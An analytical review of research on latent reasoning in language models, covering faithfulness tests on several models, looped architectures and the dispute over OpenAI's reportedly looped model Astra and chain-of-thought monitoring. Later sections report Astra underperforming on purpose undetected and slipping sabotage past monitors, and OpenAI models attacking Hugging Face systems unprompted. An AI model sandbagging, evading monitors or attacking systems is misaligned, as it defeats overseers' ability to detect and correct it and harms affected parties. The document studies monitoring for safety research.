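#### Thoughts from a question with one number changed

Ouali and colleagues ran a more informative test on their model, FLaRe. They gave each question a twin that differs in one number. In their example, Ann is 9, her brother is twice her age, and the task is to find his age in 3 years. The steps are 9×2=18 and 18+3=21. In the twin, Ann is 8, so the steps are 8×2=16 and 16+3=19. They ran the model on the twin, saved its thought, and inserted that thought while the model answered the original question. An answer of 19 means the model followed the inserted thought rather than the original question, whose answer is 21.

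The first three columns below cover pairs where the edit changes an intermediate value, as it does here. They show how often the readout of the inserted thought contained the twin's values, how often the model gave the twin's answer, and how often both happened. The last column shows how often the answer followed the inserted thought on pairs where the model could solve both questions unaided.

| Model | Readout shows twin's values | Answer is the twin's | Both | Follows, if it can solve both |
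|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 44.7% | 8.9% | 6.4% | 19.2% |
| PCCoT | 32.7% | 34.9% | 13.5% | 62.3% |
| CODI | 24.8% | 40.3% | 16.1% | 68.4% |
| FLaRe, first round | 81.0% | 44.1% | 40.5% | 91.4% |
| FLaRe, final | 81.5% | 44.1% | 41.8% | 76.1% |

Models that wrote out their steps followed inserted steps on 97% of all pairs, which shows how a model behaves when it bases its answer on its reasoning.

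Coconut's thoughts were fairly readable but rarely determined its answer, so a person who decoded them would often see a correct value that hadn't affected the answer. CODI's answer, in contrast, often depended on a thought whose readout didn't show the relevant values.

FLaRe's advantage over CODI comes mostly from decoding more of the thoughts. The two models gave the twin's answer about equally often (44% and 40% of the time). When the readout showed the twin's values, CODI gave the twin's answer about 65% of the time (16.1 out of 24.8), compared with 51% for FLaRe. This doesn't prove that CODI's readouts are more reliable, because its readable thoughts may belong to easier questions. But decoding more thoughts doesn't necessarily make each decoded thought a better predictor of the answer.

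The test can undercount FLaRe's faithful explanations. Many twins are difficult, and the model's thought for the twin often goes wrong after the first changed value. If the decoded text contained the same mistake and the model gave the resulting wrong answer, the explanation would be faithful but would still fail the test. Comparing the answer with the last number in the decoded text, even when that number is wrong, would fix this.

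In another respect the test is lenient, because FLaRe's codes represent complete solutions, including the final result. The twin's thought therefore contains both 16 and 19, and the model could copy the 19 without using the 16. The test shows that the answer can come from the thought, but not that the model reaches it through the decoded steps. Cywinski and colleagues avoided this weakness by replacing a single value in CODI. The new value affected the answer even when it came from problems with different wording.

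FLaRe's second round of training repeated Coconut's pattern on a smaller scale. Accuracy rose and the model's explanations matched its answers better, but its answers depended less on its thoughts. On pairs the model could solve, its answers followed the inserted thought 76% of the time, down from 91%. When the inserted thought came from an unrelated question, the model still answered 21.6% of questions correctly, up from 5.9%. The second round rewards right answers while the model can see the question, so the model probably learned to get more of them from the question.

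### Editing the explanation itself

The most direct test would be to change one step in the explanation, build a latent thought to match, and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, did something similar with an ordinary reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, using a natural language autoencoder to describe its activations and rebuild them from text. At 35 places in one solution, the model was about to double-check its work. Vitenko edited each description to predict that the model would continue without checking, rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and averaged the differences into one vector. Adding this vector at paragraph breaks shortened the model's output on GSM8K by 46% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

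The edit had the intended effect, but that doesn't show that the descriptions are accurate. One of them quoted a sentence that wasn't in the solution. Vitenko didn't test whether a generic text written by hand would have worked as well. When he edited the descriptions to predict more doubt, the resulting vector did not make the model express more doubt.

An experiment on latent reasoning would therefore need controls as well as edits. For the baker's problem, it could run as follows.

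1. Decode the model's thoughts and choose an intermediate result from the text, such as 24. Don't consult the reference solution.
2. Replace the thought that holds it with a realistic one that holds 25 and does not contain the new answer. Check that the decoded text now says 25.
3. Let the model recompute its later thoughts and answer the original question. The explanation predicts 19.
4. Replace the thought with another that still decodes to 24 but differs in other ways. The explanation predicts that the answer will stay at 18.
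5. Repeat this for every decoded step, on problems the model gets wrong as well as those it gets right, and report each problem separately.

If the answer stays at 18 when the text changes to 25, the decoded step is a by-product. If the answer changes while the text still says 24, the explanation leaves out something that affects the answer. The explanation is faithful for that problem only if the model behaves as predicted in both cases. Wei and colleagues' experiment on CALR comes closest to this test. In it, 75% to 80% of answers changed as predicted, but the experiment started from the known steps of each problem rather than from decoded text.

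Coconut's answer of 140 to the problem about Bailey's savings would be a good wrong answer to start with, because the readouts already suggest where the mistake is. Replacing the thought that holds 140 with one that holds 60 should correct the answer.

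## Do the results carry over to large models?

Researchers can plan an experiment like the one on Bailey's savings because Coconut is small and its intermediate results are single numbers. The clearest positive results all come from models of this kind, mostly GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B trained on written solutions to school arithmetic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that this training may have taught the models to work in readable steps, as do Cywinski and colleagues. Even a modest change can matter, since Coconut became much harder to read when its base model grew from 124 million parameters to about a billion.

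A large model would probably learn latent reasoning either from ordinary text during pretraining or through reinforcement learning, which rewards a good answer however the model reached it. Neither method gives the model correct intermediate states to learn from.

### Looped models that learned from ordinary text

Geiping and colleagues built Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter recurrent-depth model that learned to loop during pretraining. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate results in its states while it did arithmetic. They read the states with vocabulary projection and with a variant that first passes each state through the model's closing layers. If a looped model adds 2, 3 and 4 in steps, for example, 5 should rank highly in the early rounds and 9 should overtake it later.

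They found little sign of this succession. The content they could read also changed sharply from one layer of the loop to the next, and the two methods often gave different results. Extra rounds improved accuracy only slightly, and it stayed far below what models achieve by writing out their steps.

The last result makes the others hard to interpret. If more rounds barely help Huginn with arithmetic, there may be no chain of inferences to read. The study is therefore better evidence that looping doesn't automatically produce step-by-step reasoning than that such reasoning would be unreadable.

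Geiping and colleagues had already plotted how Huginn's state at each token moved from round to round. Many states settled at a fixed point, but the state at a number in a math question moved in an orbit. They suggested that the model might use such orbits for arithmetic, because earlier researchers had found periodic patterns in small networks trained to do sums. If so, a reader would need to know the angle of rotation, which a list of the nearest words wouldn't give.

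*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced stronger looped models called Ouro. (This is a different Zhu from the one who proved that latent thoughts can carry out a breadth-first search.) The Ouro models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, run their layers four times for each token, and match ordinary models several times their size on many benchmarks. Training scores the model's prediction after every round, so the output layer can decode the state from each round.

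Zhu and colleagues claim that this makes Ouro's reasoning more faithful than a written chain of thought. They tested this by having models judge whether two questions posted on Quora mean the same thing, which is often debatable. For an ordinary reasoning model, a simple probe could predict the final answer almost perfectly before the model had written any reasoning, so the written reasoning seems to have had very little effect on the answer. Ouro's answers often changed between rounds, which the researchers take as a sign that the later rounds contribute to the reasoning.

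They also acknowledge that they could not run the standard test, an intervention on Ouro's latent process. Checking whether the answer changes between rounds is a weak substitute. A change shows that the answer wasn't yet settled, but not what caused the change, and a model whose answers changed at random would also pass. The readout after each round is also only a draft answer, like the successive guesses of the Implicit ReasoNet.

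### Agents that alternate between text and latent thoughts

The largest model with detailed public tests of its latent thoughts has 14 billion parameters. It is one of the HybridAgents, which Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026) built from Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*. (A different Zou argued that latent reasoning suits exploration better than exact calculation.) An agent here is a model that uses tools over several turns. These agents use a web search engine and a program that runs Python code.

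A HybridAgent writes text until it produces a marker that opens latent mode. From then on, it stops choosing words. A small added network, HybridLink, turns each final hidden state h into the next input:

e = h + W₂ σ(W₁h)

W₁ and W₂ are learned weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The agent leaves latent mode and returns to writing text when e is closer in direction to the vector for a closing marker than to the vector for any other token. The agent needs text to call its tools and give its answer, but it chooses when to use each mode.

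Reading a latent thought works the same way. Zou and colleagues find the token whose input vector is closest to the thought, and a stretch of latent mode becomes a string of rough text. They present this readability as a surprise, but their training aims at it. They start from written solutions, assign some of the steps to latent mode, and train HybridLink to minimize

λ₁(1 − cos(e, u)) + λ₂‖e − u‖²

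where u is the input vector of the word that the solution has at that point, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two terms. Each thought therefore learns to imitate a particular word, a much tighter constraint than anything in Coconut or CODI.

The 14-billion-parameter agent was then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, valid formatting and the use of both tools, but not readable thoughts. During this stage, the agent moved more of its reasoning into latent mode. Of the evidence here, this stage comes closest to the conditions under which a large model might shift away from reasoning in words.

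#### Do the agents use what the readouts show?

Zou and colleagues altered the thoughts of the finished agents on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style math problems. The table shows accuracy.

| What the agent receives in latent mode | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Its own thoughts | 84.6% | 88.2% |
| The nearest word to each thought | 82.6% | 87.2% |
| Its own thoughts in shuffled order | 73.2% | 76.4% |
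| One thought per stretch, then back to text | 72.2% | 75.0% |
| The average thought | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Thoughts from another problem | 44.8% | 48.6% |
| No latent mode, only text | 80.4% | 78.8% |

The second row is the most useful for explanation, because the agent there continues from the readout alone. It loses only one or two points, so the nearest words contain almost everything it needs from its thoughts. However, replacing a thought with its nearest word changed the vector by only about 20% of its length, and the agents might perform about as well after any change that small. The small change also means that the thoughts still lay close to words after reinforcement learning.

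The agents also clearly depend on the content of their thoughts. Replacing their thoughts with those from another problem lowered their scores by about 40 points, far more than having no latent mode did. Render-of-Thought, by contrast, did nearly as well with another problem's vectors as with its own.

The order of the thoughts matters less than a reader of the decoded text might expect. The agents still solved about three-quarters of the problems when their thoughts were shuffled within each stretch, and they did about as well with a single thought per stretch. The text between the stretches may contain much of the reasoning, or these problems may not need all of it. Zou and colleagues didn't test whether replacing one decoded number with another changes the answer as predicted, although this would be easy in a model that can run on word vectors.

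It's also unclear how much of this is the kind of latent reasoning that worries people. On one set of math problems, the 14-billion-parameter agent used 284 text tokens and 183 latent steps, while a text-only agent of the same size used 497 tokens. If the two agents solved the problems in similar ways, the 183 latent steps replaced about 213 text tokens. The agent appears to be producing much the same text internally.

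The design does improve performance. Averaged over the benchmarks, HybridAgents scored 10.4% higher in relative terms than comparable models after reinforcement learning and ran 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast as text-based ones. The gain was small on MATH500, where the larger agent scored 88.2% and the best text-only agent 87.4%. It was bigger on WebWalker, a test of finding information on websites, where the scores were 49.5% and 40.5%.

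These results show that a model of moderate size can reason in vectors and stay readable if its designers tie each vector to a word, and that a fairly short period of reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make it unreadable. They don't show what happens when the vectors aren't tied to words. In *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (2026), an agent's latent mode learns from a teacher model's actions, and reinforcement learning then rewards latent reasoning only if the task still succeeds. Neither stage requires the latent thoughts to resemble words.

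### OpenAI's Astra

The question became a public dispute on September 1, 2026, when the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, used recurrent depth. The report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). Neuralese is a nickname for AI reasoning in a form that people can't read.

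Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety research group Redwood Research, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry", as Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might copy and extend the technique.

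Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here means the number of operations a model must perform in sequence before it produces a token. GPT-4, from 2023, could do fairly little in one pass, so Hashim infers that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning.

The limit allows some looping. A model with as many layers as GPT-4 would be twice as deep as GPT-4 if it ran half of its layers three times (½ + 3 × ½ = 2). *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* records Greenblatt's objection that Astra might have a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. This is technically possible, since Huginn can make good use of 64 rounds although it rarely ran that many in training. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra could do the same.

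Depth is also an incomplete measure of how much a model can do without writing out its steps. It limits the number of consecutive operations but not how much each one accomplishes, so a better-trained model can do more at the same depth. It doesn't indicate whether people can read the model's reasoning, either. A HybridAgent can pass through all its layers many times in a row without writing any text, and its thoughts are still readable.

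#### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning in innocent-looking text. The overview also reports that Astra breaks safety and security rules less often than Sol.

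The overview doesn't give a cause for the decline or mention recurrence. Neither does the training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which briefly covers data filtering and the use of reinforcement learning to teach OpenAI's reasoning models to think before they answer.

Pachocki had promised to explain why he expected monitoring to become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". He is a co-author of OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which appeared on November 10. It examines two rough indicators: how well a model reasons without writing anything and how well it can control what it writes. The first improves as a model gets better at predicting text in pretraining, and with some architecture changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase the second.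 OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

This supports Pachocki's claim that the trend doesn't depend on architecture, but it also means that architecture can add to it.

| Claim about Astra | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| It runs some of its layers repeatedly | An anonymous source. Pachocki didn't deny it, and Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers defended the company by pointing to limits on its use of looping |
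| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's public statement, without the number of layers or loops |
| It is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own tests |
| Looping made it harder to monitor | An inference by critics, which OpenAI's launch documents neither confirm nor rule out |
| OpenAI could easily increase the looping | A possibility that Greenblatt raised |

Three months later, Astra's recurrence has still not been strictly confirmed. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on December 5, describes Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

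### Should developers keep reasoning in text?

The case for reasoning in text predates Astra. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that models which think in human language give people a rare chance to notice an intention to misbehave. Pachocki was one of the paper's contributors, who came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations. They accept that monitoring this reasoning misses some misbehavior, but because the chance may be easily lost, they ask developers to consider how their design decisions affect it. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, the paper also asked developers to report changes that affect it.

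Monitoring has already been useful in practice. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened. No method for reading latent states has been tested in such an incident.

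Training may also be able to repair written reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a final training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. Monitoring improved in all three models whose written reasoning they had deliberately made worse. They didn't reward the model for satisfying a particular monitor, which could have taught the model to hide things.

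The case for accepting latent reasoning starts with the fact that written reasoning can leave out what drove an answer. Astra's growing control over its own chain of thought suggests that this problem is getting worse. Evidence from outside the companies comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. A latent state is at least part of the computation, whereas a written explanation may be made up afterwards. Zhu and colleagues make this argument for Ouro. The J-lens experiments on Claude models show that researchers can sometimes read an unwritten step in a large model and change the answer by changing that step.

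The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka defends looping on narrower grounds. He argues that more rounds may let a model write fewer intermediate steps, but a bigger model would have the same effect, and nobody treats making a model bigger as crossing a red line. This is a fair objection to singling out looping, but it's equally a reason to worry about size. Making an ordinary model deeper requires training, though, while a looped model may only need to run for longer. That is why Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, fears that OpenAI could "massively increase the recurrence" later, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026).

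The argument that latent states are easier to interpret than misleading text has a bigger gap. Ordinary models have internal states too, and the J-lens results come from models that also write out their reasoning. A developer who keeps reasoning in text can therefore read both the text and the states. Moving more of the reasoning into the states helps people interpret it only if the new states are more readable than the old ones. Ouro's training after every round and HybridAgent's word-like thoughts might make them more readable, but looping alone didn't do so in Huginn.

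Readable states could also lose their value, as text can. Zou and colleagues suggest that a critic could read latent thoughts during training, reward good ones and stop a run when its reasoning goes wrong. Training this way might teach a model to produce thoughts that read well. Zou and colleagues also see it as an advantage that only the provider can read the thoughts, since this protects its trade secrets, but it would leave users and outside investigators with less to check.

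Present evidence favors keeping reasoning in text, mainly because readers can combine it with reading the model's internal states. The case is weaker than it was in 2025, because OpenAI's results suggest that text will become less informative even if nobody builds another looped model.

### Measurements that would decide between them

The experiments needed on a large model are mostly scaled-up versions of the ones on CODI and CALR. The model should be compared with a version without loops, trained on the same data with the same amount of computation, because otherwise Raschka's objection would apply to every result.

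1. **Measure what the model can do silently.** Switch off written reasoning and find how long a task, in skilled-human time, the model can complete. draganover wants every leading lab to publish this figure, as OpenAI has done. A looped model should have one for each number of rounds.
2. **Turn the dial.** Run the model for more rounds than its developer uses, with and without a little extra training. Greenblatt has asked OpenAI whether this would make Astra more capable. If it wouldn't, much of the alarm about Astra loses its basis.
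3. **Change a step that someone has read.** Run the replacement test proposed for the baker's problem on the model's states, then edit the same step in its written reasoning. Whichever edit predicts the answer more reliably points to the more faithful record for that task.
4. **Try to catch the model.** Give it a secret task, such as the sabotage in OpenAI's tests, and compare monitors that see only the text, only the states, or both.

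HybridAgents have been given only a mild version of the fourth test. Monitors given the agents' text but not their latent thoughts could tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as they could for text-only agents, or better. But a wrong answer to a math problem is much easier to spot than a concealed plan, and the agents had no incentive to hide anything.

Only a developer, or an evaluator with access to the model's internals, can run most of these tests on a model like Astra. The fourth test matters most for the policy dispute. If monitors that read the states catch most of the sabotage that text monitors miss, and still do so as the number of rounds rises, developers could reasonably let models do more of their reasoning in vectors. If each added round lets the model do more without writing it out, while the monitors catch less, the loops are reducing human oversight and reading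 the states doesn't restore it.
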